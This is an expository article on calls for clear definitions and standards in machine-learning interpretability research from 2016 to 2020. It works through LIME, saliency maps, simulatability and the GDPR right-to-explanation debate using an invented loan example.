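# Calls for clear definitions and scientific standards in interpretability research, 2016 to 2020, and their effect on how explanations are measured

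## Interpretability research before the calls for rigour

Interpretability research is the branch of machine learning that studies whether people can understand how a trained model works or why it gave a particular output. Much of it consists of explanation methods, which are procedures that produce an account of a model's behaviour for people. Between 2016 and 2020, a number of researchers complained that the field had no agreed definition of "interpretable" and no agreed way to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

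### One loan, three models

A supervised model is a rule for making predictions, fitted to past cases with known outcomes. For example, a bank may have records of old loans, each listing facts about the borrower (the features) and whether the loan was repaid (the label). A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions match the labels well. The bank then tests the model on loans it kept out of training and counts the mistakes. Lipton (2016) pointed out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that common scores like this one need only the predictions and the true labels, so they work for any supervised model, however opaque.

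Take an invented applicant. Her credit accounts are four years old on average, she has made two late payments, and four tenths of her income goes to debt. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

score = 3 + 0.5 × (account age) − 1 × (late payments) − 1 × (tenths of income going to debt)

That comes to 3 + 2 − 2 − 4 = −1. If the bank lends at zero or above, she gets no loan, and anyone can see that one fewer late payment would have changed the answer. Real credit scoring is fairly similar. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, uses logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. Lipton notes that the company gives interpretability as a reason for using it.

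A decision tree reaches a decision through a sequence of tests. For example, a loan application might be refused if the applicant has made more than one late payment and has more than three tenths of their income going to debt. The path through the tree is also the reason for the refusal.

A neural network passes the features through layers of small units, each of which takes a weighted sum and then applies some simple non-linear step. In this tiny one, the step turns negative sums into zero:

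- unit 1 = max(0, late payments + debt − 4) = 2
- unit 2 = max(0, account age − late payments − 1) = 1
- score = unit 2 − unit 1 = −1

She gets no loan here either. With two units, a patient reader can still follow the arithmetic, but it is already harder to tell how much a late payment counts against her, because late payments enter the calculation twice and their effect depends on the other features. Networks in practical use can have thousands of units in a single layer.

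### Two explanations of the same refusal

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from the linear case, where the size of a weight shows how much its feature matters. A network has no single weight per feature. Close to any one input, though, it behaves roughly like a linear model, and calculus supplies the weights. For a class score S and a particular image I₀,

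S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, with w = ∂S/∂I at I₀.

Each entry of w is the rate at which the score changes with the value of one pixel. A saliency map shows the absolute values of these entries as an image, which is brightest where a small change in a pixel would change the score most. Computing it takes one backward pass through the network.

In the loan network, the derivatives for this applicant are +1 for account age, −2 for late payments and −1 for debt. The "map" shows their absolute values, 1, 2 and 1, so late payments stand out. This result holds for her but not for the network in general. If her accounts were two years old instead of four, unit 2 would output zero, and the derivative for account age would be zero too.

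LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, needs no access to the inside of the model. It makes many altered copies of the input by removing parts of it, such as words from a text or patches from an image. It runs the model on every copy, gives more weight to the copies closest to the original, and fits a simple linear model to the results. Formally, the explanation is the simple model g that minimises

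L(f, g, π) + Ω(g),

where f is the model under study, π measures closeness to the original input, L is the weighted squared error of g as a stand-in for f, and Ω is a penalty on complexity. For text the penalty is a hard cap on the number of words in the explanation.

A loan application has no words to delete, so suppose we "remove" a fact by replacing it with a better value: accounts six years old, no late payments, debt at 20% of income. Suppose also that each replacement halves the copy's weight.

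| Account age | Late payments | Debt (tenths) | Network's score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1/2 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 6 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1/4 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1/4 |
| 6 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 1/8 |

The best-fitting linear model deducts about 3.3 points for the applicant's late payments, 2 for her young accounts and 1.3 for her debt. Both methods produce a feature attribution, a score for each feature showing how much it contributed. Both rank late payments first, but the derivatives rank account age and debt equally, while LIME ranks account age higher. The LIME result also depends on which account age is substituted for the applicant's, a choice nobody would notice in the finished chart. Substituting eight years instead of six doubles the deduction for account age to 4 points, which makes it the main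 reason for the refusal, and neither method gives the applicant a way to tell which explanation is right.

### What counted as evidence in 2016

The easiest way to support a claim of interpretability was to choose a model from a class considered interpretable. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability*, describe researchers who first declare some class of models interpretable (linear models with few features, lists of rules, even sums of many decision trees) and then try to improve predictions within that class. Researchers generally agreed on how to rank the classes. A well-known chart puts decision trees at the explainable end and deep neural networks at the accurate end, but it isn't based on measurements, and Gunning and Aha (2019), who reproduce it in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, call it "notional". Lipton was already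 questioning whether linear models deserved their reputation for interpretability.

Other papers showed that explanations helped people do a task. The LIME paper is one of the better examples. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell Christian from atheist newsgroup posts, and it scored 94% on held-out posts. LIME's explanations showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were atheist posts. The classifier scored only 57.3% on a new set of web pages about religion. A version trained without many of these accidental clues scored lower on the held-out posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%). Choosing by held-out accuracy would therefore have selected the model that generalised worse, but people with no training in machine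 learning usually chose the better one after seeing the explanations.

In another experiment, the same team deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, and ten of the students trusted it. After the students saw LIME's explanations, three trusted it, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25. There was no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, though a second look alone seems unlikely to produce a jump that large. The bigger limit is that the flaw was crude and planted, so the students' success in catching it is little evidence of whether LIME would help a loan officer.

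Some papers relied mostly on pictures. Simonyan and colleagues printed saliency maps for randomly selected test images, and the bright areas tended to fall on the object. They also used the maps to draw boxes around objects in a localisation contest. These boxes missed the object in 46.4% of images, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on human-drawn boxes. That is a respectable result for a network trained without boxes. However, the error rate measures how well the maps locate the object, but it doesn't show whether the network used those areas to recognise it.

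Doshi-Velez and Kim, who discuss the first two habits but not the pictures, thought that both rested largely on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They accepted that the prevailing notions looked reasonable to people, and that people are the right judges. But recognition alone cannot settle whether a model with few features is more interpretable than one that compares each case with a few typical examples, or whether a doctor and a loan applicant need the same thing. In *Why Interpretability*, a December 2016 workshop talk on joint work with Kim, Doshi-Velez had compared the demand for interpretability to asking for "good predictions", which is sensible but too vague to test until someone specifies the measure.

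### Why the question became pressing

Interest in interpretability grew partly because neural networks had begun to outperform other methods. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, a standard test of image recognition, a neural network made errors on 16.4% of images, compared with 26.1% for the runner-up. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wrote that there was still little insight into how such models achieved their results. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, date the field's rapid growth from around 2015, based on search and publication counts.

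Meanwhile, institutions were increasingly using models for decisions where mistakes hurt people. Courts used software to predict whether defendants would reoffend. In medicine, the standard cautionary example, which Lipton retells, came from Rich Caruana and colleagues in 2015. A model learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the data because those patients got more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed care would have taken that treatment away, and nobody could have seen the danger from the usual test score.

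The European Parliament adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016, to take effect in May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that significantly affect them. Exceptions include contracts and explicit consent, but even then a person can demand human intervention and contest the decision. Articles 13 to 15 require "meaningful information about the logic involved". Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, concluded that the law would in effect let people ask for an explanation of a decision about them. Fines of up to €20 million or 4% of global revenue, whichever is greater, gave companies a reason to comply.

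Lawyers disagreed almost at once about whether the GDPR created a right to explanation. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) observed that the explanation of a specific decision is mentioned only in Recital 71, in the non-binding preamble. An earlier draft had included such a right, and they thought its removal was deliberate. In their reading, people had only a "right to be informed" about how a system works in general. A lender would have to say what kinds of data go into a credit score, but not how it weighed them for a particular customer. Selbst and Powles (2017) replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* that Articles 13 to 15 amount to a right to explanation, whatever it is called.

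The second reading has since gained more support. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check, and in February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of how the decision was made (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). Handing over the algorithm would not be enough. The court suggested that it might be appropriate to tell people the extent to which different data would have changed the result. This would be easy to do for the invented applicant, whom the network would have approved if she had made one late payment instead of two.

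When the calls for rigour began, it was not settled whether the EU's General Data Protection Regulation would require explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim, writing in early 2017, assumed that it would by 2018 and cited this as a reason for urgency, so a contested reading of the regulation helped to set a research agenda.

In August 2016 DARPA, the American military's research agency, invited proposals for a four-year programme it would fund. Its announcement, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), called for explanations aimed at end users, such as an intelligence analyst who has to decide whether to act on a system's recommendation. The programme began in May 2017 with 11 teams building systems and another studying the psychology of explanation. Much of the field now calls itself explainable AI, or XAI, after the programme. The programme had stricter standards of evidence than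 most papers of the day. Gunning and Aha write that measuring explainability automatically would be convenient, but that the test has to be whether explanations help users, which requires experiments on people with and without explanations.

New workshops also gave researchers places to debate interpretability. Lipton presented his paper at a workshop on human interpretability at the 2016 International Conference on Machine Learning. Doshi-Velez gave her talk at another workshop that December, and a large AI conference held a workshop on explainable AI in 2017.

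### Older versions of the worry

The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, programs that reasoned with hand-written rules, could print a trace of their inference steps as an explanation. These traces were faithful to the program's reasoning, but they were often not what users needed. *Trends and Trajectories for Explainable, Accountable and Intelligible Systems* (Abdul, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2018) mapped 289 core papers on explanation and 12,412 papers citing them, and found that the recent surge of work on interpretable machine learning was poorly connected to the expert-system literature.

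Research on topic models offers a closer precedent. These models sort the words of a large collection of documents into groups, or topics, that are supposed to be meaningful. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) wrote that most papers on topic models either showed readers some topics or simply asserted that the topics made sense. To test whether a topic made sense, they took its five most probable words, added a sixth from elsewhere, and asked people to find the intruder. Apple is easy to spot among dog, cat, horse, pig and cow, but people can only guess if the topic is incoherent. In a second task, people had to pick which of four topics did not belong to a given document.

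"Reading Tea Leaves" (2009) compared three kinds of topic model on New York Times and Wikipedia articles, with eight paid workers on each task. The model that generally did best on the standard measure, predicting unseen text, did worst at producing topics in which people could spot an added word that didn't belong. The study measured whether topics were meaningful to people, instead of relying on the impression that they were, seven years before Lipton's paper.

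### The main calls, 2016 to 2020

- **June 2016:** Lipton, on what people mean by "interpretable".
- **February 2017:** Doshi-Velez and Kim, on how to evaluate claims of interpretability.
- **June 2017:** Tim Miller, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, on what the social sciences know about explanation.
- **2017:** Miller, Piers Howe and Liz Sonenberg, *Explainable AI: Beware of Inmates Running the Asylum*, on who designs explanations and for whom.
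- **October 2018:** Julius Adebayo and colleagues, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, on control tests for saliency methods.
- **2019:** Cynthia Rudin, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, on why such decisions call for models that people can understand.
- **April 2020:** Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, on whether explanations match the model's reasoning.
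- **October 2020:** Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos, *Towards Falsifiable Interpretability Research*, on stating claims that an experiment could refute.

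## The several meanings of "interpretable"

Researchers who ranked linear models and decision trees above neural networks treated interpretability as a single property. Lipton argued that there was no such property. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Researchers often claim that a model is interpretable without saying what that means.
2. They want interpretability for different reasons, and they point to different technical properties when they claim it.
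3. So the word names several properties, and a model can have one and lack another.
4. A claim that a model is interpretable therefore means little until its author picks a definition.

Lipton concluded that researchers had no shared, unwritten understanding of "interpretable", because those who used the word wanted such different things. If they had shared one, the missing definition might not have been a problem.

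Many researchers wanted interpretable models so that they could trust them. If trusting a model means being confident that it predicts well, a good test score is enough and interpretability adds nothing. Trust could also mean feeling at ease with a model one understands, or being willing to hand over control because the model makes mistakes on the same cases as people do. Other researchers wanted clues about cause and effect, some assurance that a model would cope with new conditions, useful information for a human decision-maker, or a way to check for discrimination. In Lipton's view, a test score doesn't capture these aims.

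Lipton's case that "interpretable" has several meanings is stronger where the technical notions conflict than where only the motives differ. People can want the same property for different reasons, as a surgeon and a cook both want sharp knives. But some researchers said that people are interpretable because they can explain their decisions, while others said that a model is interpretable if we understand the mechanism behind its outputs. By the second standard people are not interpretable, since nobody can trace a decision through a brain, so these researchers can't have been talking about the same property. Lipton chose examples rather than counting papers, so the argument shows that usage varied but not how often authors left the word undefined.

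### Simulatability

Lipton divides the technical notions of interpretability into transparency and post-hoc explanation. Transparency means understanding how a model works from the model itself, and it can apply to the whole model, its parts, or the procedure that trained it. Post-hoc explanation means getting information out of a model after training, possibly without learning how it works.

Simulatability applies to the whole model. A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation that leads to the prediction in a reasonable time. "Reasonable" is vague, though Lipton notes that the limits of human cognition keep disagreement about it within a few orders of magnitude.

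Simulatability fits the usual ranking of models badly. Take three models, count each multiplication, addition, comparison or zeroing of a negative sum as one operation, and allow a person five seconds for each:

| Model | Size | Operations per prediction | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, 10,000 features | 10,000 weights, 1 constant | 20,000 | 28 hours |
| Full decision tree, depth 20 | 1,048,575 tests, 1,048,576 leaves | 20 | under 2 minutes |
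| Network, 5 inputs, 3 hidden units | 18 weights, 4 constants | 39 | just over 3 minutes |

The neural network is simulatable and the linear model clearly is not. The tree is harder to judge. A loan applicant could follow her own path through it in two minutes, but a regulator who wanted to understand the whole tree would have a million leaves to read, which at five seconds each would take about two months of nonstop reading. For this reason, Lipton suggested that simulatability might take two forms, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed to make a prediction.

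The choice between them matters in practice. *Learning Optimal Fair Classification Trees* (2022) proposes a measure called decision complexity, which is meant to capture part of simulatability. It counts every node in a tree and every connection in a network. By that measure, the tree above scores 2,097,151 and the network scores 18, although the tree needs about half as many steps to reach a decision.

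*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people can carry out a model's steps themselves. The study recruited 1,000 people online and gave each of them a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network with three units per hidden layer. The models had between two and five inputs. For the regression and the network, participants got a form with a blank for each intermediate result. They worked out the model's yes-or-no answer for one set of input values, then said what it would be after a small change to those values, this time without blanks for the intermediate results.

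Among the 930 people who passed an arithmetic check and said they had tried, 77% simulated the tree correctly, 64% the regression and 60% the network. Guessing would give 50%. On the changed input, 77% were correct for the tree and 62% for the regression, but only 54% for the network, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from guessing. Some participants spent over half an hour on a network.

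Three minutes with a pencil was therefore optimistic, and the usual ranking holds up better in tests with people than in theory. Still, the difference between regression and networks on plain simulation was small enough to be chance. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, which took more than about 100 operations by the researchers' finer count. Nobody was given a tree or a regression of that size, so the study can't show whether participants failed because of the number of operations or because of something about networks. Slack and colleagues treat simulation as a minimum requirement, which seems right, because a person can fill in every blank correctly and still have no idea what the model is doing.

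### Decomposability and algorithmic transparency

A model is decomposable if each of its inputs, parameters and calculations has an intuitive explanation. The linear loan model qualifies because it subtracts one point for each late payment, which anyone can understand. Simple arithmetic is not enough if a model's inputs are anonymous ("variable 17") or heavily engineered.

Lipton warned against accepting this notion too easily, since a weight can look meaningful and still mislead. In Lipton's example, the weight of flu vaccination in a model of flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 800 of 1,000 old people and 200 of 1,000 young people are vaccinated. Vaccination lowers the risk of flu by two percentage points in both groups, from 12% to 10% among the old and from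 3% to 1% among the young.

A linear model that knows only who had the vaccine compares 82 cases among 1,000 vaccinated people with 48 cases among 1,000 unvaccinated people:

risk (%) = 4.8 + 3.4 × vaccinated

Adding age gives

risk (%) = 3 − 2 × vaccinated + 9 × old

Both models fit the averages in their data, and in both the vaccination weight can be described in plain language. In the smaller model, the weight means that vaccinated people get more flu, which is true, but a careless reader will conclude that the vaccine causes it. Decomposability guarantees that a person can put a weight into words, but that description may no longer hold when someone adds a column to the data.

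Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For linear models, we understand the shape of the error surface and can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on new data. This could reassure a bank that retrains its model automatically every month. Lipton wrote that the training procedures for deep networks clearly work, but that nobody could guarantee in advance that they would work on a new problem. The guarantee of a unique solution for linear models fails if the loan file lists the applicant's debt twice under different names. The model can then split the weight of −1 between the two columns in infinitely many ways without changing its predictions, and the solution is unique only if training includes an extra rule, such as a penalty on large weights.

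People have none of these three properties, as Lipton points out. If we call people interpretable, it has to be in some other sense.

### Four kinds of post-hoc explanation

That other sense is post-hoc explanation, of which Lipton describes four common kinds.

A model can come with explanations in words. In one system Lipton describes, one model chooses actions and a second model turns the first's internal state into a verbal account of its strategy. The second model was trained to imitate human players' explanations of their own play, so it was rewarded for sounding like a player, whether or not its account matched the reasons for the action.

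Researchers use visualisation to try to show what a network has learned. Google researchers altered an image step by step so that it excited chosen units more strongly. Dog faces appeared all over it, probably because the network had trained on so many pictures of animals. Other researchers reconstructed an image from the values deep inside a network, which shows how much of the original survives there.

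Local explanations, such as saliency maps and LIME, apply to a single input. Lipton cautions that moving by one pixel may produce a very different saliency map.

Explanation by example presents the cases that the model treats as most similar to the present one. For a neural network, these are the cases whose hidden-unit activity is closest to that of the present case. Doctors do something similar when they cite case studies to support a treatment.

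A refused applicant could receive all four kinds of explanation, including a list of past borrowers who resembled her and defaulted, without learning that the network had two hidden units. These explanations let the bank keep its most accurate model, but someone could tune them until people like them. Lipton compared this risk to college admissions, where officials have attributed decisions to qualities like "leadership" that disguised racial or gender discrimination. Rudin later argued that high-stakes decisions shouldn't rest on post-hoc explanations.

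The two groups of notions require different evidence. Researchers can show transparency directly, for instance by printing the model, but if they offer post-hoc explanations, they must state the purpose of those explanations and show that they serve it. Lipton thought that explanations meant to help people contest a decision would need to make claims that could turn out false, and to provide a way to change the decision if the claims were false. Little published work had considered this.

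### Are linear models more interpretable than deep networks?

On algorithmic transparency, yes, and Lipton calls this uncontroversial. On simulatability it depends on size, as the 28-hour linear model shows.

Decomposability, as Lipton defines it, requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning. Deep networks can have more meaningful inputs than linear models, because they usually take raw or lightly processed data, such as pixels or blood-pressure readings, while a linear model often needs elaborate hand-made features to predict as well. Lipton and two colleagues had found this with medical records, where linear models could approach the accuracy of neural networks only by giving up decomposability. Linear models still have more meaningful weights, since the thousands of weights inside a network rarely have an intuitive meaning. Networks have a clearer advantage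 in post-hoc explanation, because they learn rich internal representations that researchers can visualise, put into words or cluster.

One could suspect that all this variety comes from vague definitions, and that a mathematical one would settle the matter. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, tried one. They call one class of models more interpretable than another if a computer can answer questions about its decisions with fundamentally less work. For a refused loan applicant, their three questions would be:

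- What is the smallest number of facts about her that would have to change for the bank to approve the loan?
- What is the smallest set of her facts that guarantees a refusal, whatever the rest of her file contains?
- Of all possible applicants who share certain facts with her, how many would get a loan?

They proved the following for models with yes-or-no inputs. "Easy" means the work grows manageably with the size of the model, and "hard" means that, under standard assumptions, it does not.

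| Question | Tree-like models | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | easy | easy | hard |
| Smallest sufficient set | hard | easy | harder still |
| Counting approvals | easy | hard | hard |

Linear models rank above networks on two questions and tie with them on the third. Trees rank above networks on all three. Neither trees nor linear models rank higher overall, so even with a formal definition the ranking depends on what the applicant wants to know.

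Later work in this style has produced less tidy results. According to *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025), combining just two linear models makes such questions intractable, whereas cutting an ensemble of trees down to a few makes it easier to explain. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) compares explaining one decision with explaining all of them. It reports that for networks and decision trees, finding the smallest set of features that settles every decision is computationally easier than finding the smallest set that settles one, while for linear models it is harder.

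These theorems describe how a computer's work grows in the worst case, so they have little bearing on a small network that a person can read in full. Barceló and colleagues wanted to know whether the folklore had any formal counterpart, and it partly does. They don't claim to have found the right notion of interpretability.

### Hammers, nails and suitcases

Lipton (2017) returned to the subject more impatiently in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* The title comes from an imaginary researcher who insists that doctors will reject a neural network's diagnosis unless it comes with an explanation. Lipton complained that hardly anyone had asked doctors what they wanted, and that researchers had too many methods and no agreement on which problems those methods should solve.

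Lipton asked whether a linear model is interpretable and gave three answers. It is if the word means simple. It may be, with post-hoc methods, if the word means able to give verbal explanations. It is "decidedly not" if the word means able to explain what in the world its predictions depend on. The answers for a human decision-maker are nearly the opposite. Lipton used this against both critics and supporters of the field. The critics said that people aren't interpretable either, so nobody should demand interpretability of machines. Lipton replied that people plainly can explain many of their actions, and that the critics themselves keep asking others for explanations.

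In 2016 the main demand was that authors choose a definition. The 2017 paper adds that they should also ask which definitions matter and whether any explanation method could deliver what people want. For example, no explanation method could satisfy borrowers who insist that whoever decides on their loan should understand what a loan is, because a model that only maps features to labels has no such understanding. Some complaints about neural networks are of this kind. Replacing a network with a linear model because the network can't tell essential correlations from accidental ones wouldn't help, since linear models can't either.

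Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, treated the problem as one of several bad habits in machine learning papers. They called "interpretability" a suitcase word, Marvin Minsky's term for words like "consciousness" that combine many meanings. Two papers can seem to discuss the same concept when they are using the word for different ones. Lipton and Steinhardt also cited "generalization", which can mean doing well on held-out data from the same source or doing well in the wider world. Researchers who confuse the two overestimate their systems.

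They didn't want to ban suitcase words. Such words make good names for aspirations, and "artificial intelligence" is a good name for a university department. But they cause problems when someone uses one in a technical argument as if it stood for a single quantity that a model could have more or less of.

### Two attempts to unpack the word

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human. This definition focuses on the person but doesn't require the explanation to be true. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) addressed this by judging explanations on two scales, interpretability and completeness. Interpretability is how well people can understand the explanation's description of the system's internals. Completeness is how accurately the explanation describes the system's operation,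 which lets a person anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations.

The more complete an explanation is, the harder it tends to be to understand. Any network can be explained completely by listing all its parameters and operations. For ResNet, a popular image classifier, that means about 50 million parameters and 10 billion operations for a single image. At five seconds per operation, a person would need about 1,600 years to work through them. A one-line summary is easy to read but has very little predictive power. Gilpin and colleagues therefore want researchers to judge a method by how it performs along the whole curve from simple to complete. They also think it unethical to win people's trust with a simplified description whose limitations they can't understand.

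This usefully establishes that being easy to understand and being accurate are separate achievements, and that researchers need to report both for any method. It leaves open how to measure either for most kinds of explanation, and how much completeness is enough. The paper reserves the word "explainable" for models that have both qualities, so explainable models are always interpretable but not the reverse. Yet it also describes explainable models as able to summarise the reasons for their behaviour, gain users' trust "or" produce insights about causes. Because of that "or", a model that gained trust with a false explanation could count as explainable, so the word again has several meanings.

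Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Definitions, methods, and applications in interpretable machine learning*, defined an activity instead of a property. Interpretable machine learning, for them, is the extraction of relevant knowledge from a model about relationships that the data contain or that the model has learned. They propose three tests:

- Predictive accuracy: how well the model captures the relationships in the data.
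- Descriptive accuracy: how well the interpretation captures what the model learned.
- Relevancy: whether the interpretation gives a particular audience insight into the problem they care about.

In the loan example, the network could be bad at predicting who repays, LIME's chart could misdescribe the network, or the chart could be correct but of no use to the applicant. The framework is valuable mainly because it distinguishes these failures, which have different remedies. It also explains why one interpretation won't suit everybody. In genomics, a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each need something different from the same model, although the explanations they get should be consistent.

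The framework doesn't provide a way to score descriptive accuracy or relevancy. It also doesn't cover causation, since Murdoch and colleagues hold that interpretation methods can't verify whether a relationship is causal. The misleading flu model could therefore have perfect descriptive accuracy, because its weight is exactly what the model learned.

An earlier draft by Murdoch and colleagues contains a real case of the same kind, from the lawsuit over Harvard's treatment of Asian applicants. An initial analysis by Harvard's own research office found a significant negative weight, −0.418, on being Asian and not from a low-income family. When Harvard's expert added other variables, the effect of race was no longer significant. Murdoch and colleagues fault both sides, because regressions like these establish association at best. The draft also defined the field more narrowly than the published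 version did. It covered only knowledge about the domain, which would seem to exclude an audit that finds a model has learned something wrong. The published version added relationships "learned by the model".

Other fields have since adopted these terms, with mixed results. Lipton introduced simulatability and decomposability to stop people from calling a model interpretable because of its class. The biology review *Interpretable machine learning methods for predictions in systems biology from omics data* uses both terms, but it counts a study's model as "well-interpretable" if experts have said that models of that class often have such a property, or if the model obviously has one. Linear and logistic regression qualify automatically, no matter how many features they use, even though omics datasets can have thousands.

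### Does a science need an agreed definition?

Biology has progressed without a single agreed definition of a species. Interpretability researchers might say their field can do the same by building tools, seeing which ones help, and leaving the definition for later or never. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) give this view a practical form in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. They share the worry that much interpretability work has had little practical impact, but they think the field lacks a criterion for evaluating it. They propose actionability, the extent to which an insight lets people make concrete decisions or interventions outside interpretability research. If an explanation helps an engineer find and fix a fault, that is evidence of its value even without an agreed definition of "interpretable".

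The objection is right about the field as a whole, since some of the best early evidence came from researchers who never settled what "interpretable" means. Ribeiro and colleagues counted how many students noticed the snow behind the wolves, and Chang and colleagues counted how often people spotted the intruding word. But these researchers did define what they were measuring. In 2016 Lipton asked only that each claim fix a definition, not that everyone adopt the same one. Orgad and colleagues' proposal also meets this demand, because actionability is a specific standard that a method can fail. Research can't make progress on a bare statement that one model is more interpretable than another, because two researchers can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the statement is true.

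In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) respond to the view that interpretability has no universal mathematical definition and never will. They argue that the lack of one has created enough ambiguity to hold the field back, and they propose four conditions for interpretability. A person must be able to predict the model's outputs. The model must discard input details that don't matter for the task. Its variables must mean what the person takes them to mean, and its structure must be one the person can reason with.

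They illustrate the last condition with a model that tends to answer "yes" when exactly one of two switches is on. A student who can think only in weighted sums can't represent it, because if each switch alone raises the score, both together must raise it further. A researcher who allows a correction for the case where both are on can represent it, so the model is interpretable for the researcher but not for the student. This is a neat way to make a universal definition depend on the user, but it takes the user's way of reasoning as given, and most of the effort in applying the definition would go into finding out how a real doctor or borrower reasons.

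### Definitions still differ in 2026

Specialists continue to write definitions for their own purposes. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) notes that no definition is universally agreed and constructs its own for actuaries. In physics, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, tie interpretability to a model's structure and explainability to its scientific content. They call a model interpretable if people can understand or approximate how it gets from input to output, and explainable if people can also connect what it has learned to existing knowledge of the subject. They say it is an open question whether these definitions are good.

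Their version of interpretability depends partly on whether people have access to the model. A proprietary language model ranks lowest on their scale because outsiders can't inspect it, so a company could make the same network more interpretable by publishing its code and weights. Publishing them would not make a model with billions of parameters any more interpretable under Lipton's notion of simulatability.

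Gambhir and colleagues agree with Gilpin and colleagues that a model can be interpretable without being explainable, but they mean different things by this. Astronomers use a short formula, with parameters fitted to simulations, to describe how the density of dark matter changes with distance from the centre of a galaxy's halo. Anyone can read the formula, and it fully describes what the model does, so by Gilpin and colleagues' standard it is interpretable and complete, and therefore explainable. Gambhir and colleagues use such models as an example of a failure of explainability, because nobody can say why the formula has the shape it does.

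## When a model needs to be explained

Even a researcher who has settled on a definition of "interpretable" may have no need for an interpretable model. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, a revision of their roadmap, give two conditions, either of which makes explanation unnecessary:

1. Unacceptable results have no significant consequences.
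2. People have studied the problem well enough, and validated the system enough in real use, to trust its decisions even if it isn't perfect.

Their examples are ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. A mistake in collision avoidance could kill hundreds of people, so that example must fall under the second condition, which means that high stakes alone don't create a need for explanation.

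### Incompleteness and uncertainty

In their view, a model needs to be explained when the problem has not been fully formalised. The formal objective leaves out something people want from the system, so they can neither train the system to provide it nor score how well it does. For example, a bank trains its network to predict repayment. The bank also wants to treat applicants fairly, but the training objective has no term for fairness.

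Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's location that combines several sensors may be uncertain, but people can quantify that uncertainty and reason about it formally. Suppose one radar puts the missile 10 km away, with a standard error of 0.3 km, and another puts it at 10.5 km, with a standard error of 0.4 km. If the errors are independent, the best estimate weights each reading by the inverse of its squared error:

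distance = 0.64 × 10 + 0.36 × 10.5 = 10.18 km, with a standard error of 0.24 km

A commander can act on this without knowing how radar works. But if nobody built the system to consider that the object might be a passenger plane, the standard error of 0.24 km doesn't account for that possibility. More readings would shrink the standard error, but it still wouldn't account for a passenger plane.

Which problems need explanation changes as research advances. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that researchers have turned some ideas of fairness and privacy into formal criteria and studied them rigorously without needing interpretability. A gap may therefore no longer require explanation once someone finds a way to measure what was missing.

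They describe five scenarios in which the problem statement is incomplete:

- Scientific understanding: a scientist wants knowledge, but nobody can state completely what knowledge is. The best a scientist can do is ask for explanations and turn them into knowledge.
- Safety: nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, so no set of tests covers them all.
- Ethics: a bank's notion of fairness may be too abstract to write into code. Even if the bank protects the groups it knows about, it may miss biases it hasn't thought of. Nobody set out to build gender bias into word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in many language systems, and it came to light only afterwards.
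- Mismatched objectives: a clinical system may optimise cholesterol control without considering whether patients will stick to the treatment.
- Multi-objective trade-offs: privacy can compete with prediction quality. Even if both have exact definitions, people may not know how much of one they lose by gaining the other.

The case for explanation is weakest in the trade-off scenario. A bank that wants to know how much accuracy it gives up for privacy can train twenty models with different privacy settings and plot the results, without understanding how any of them works.

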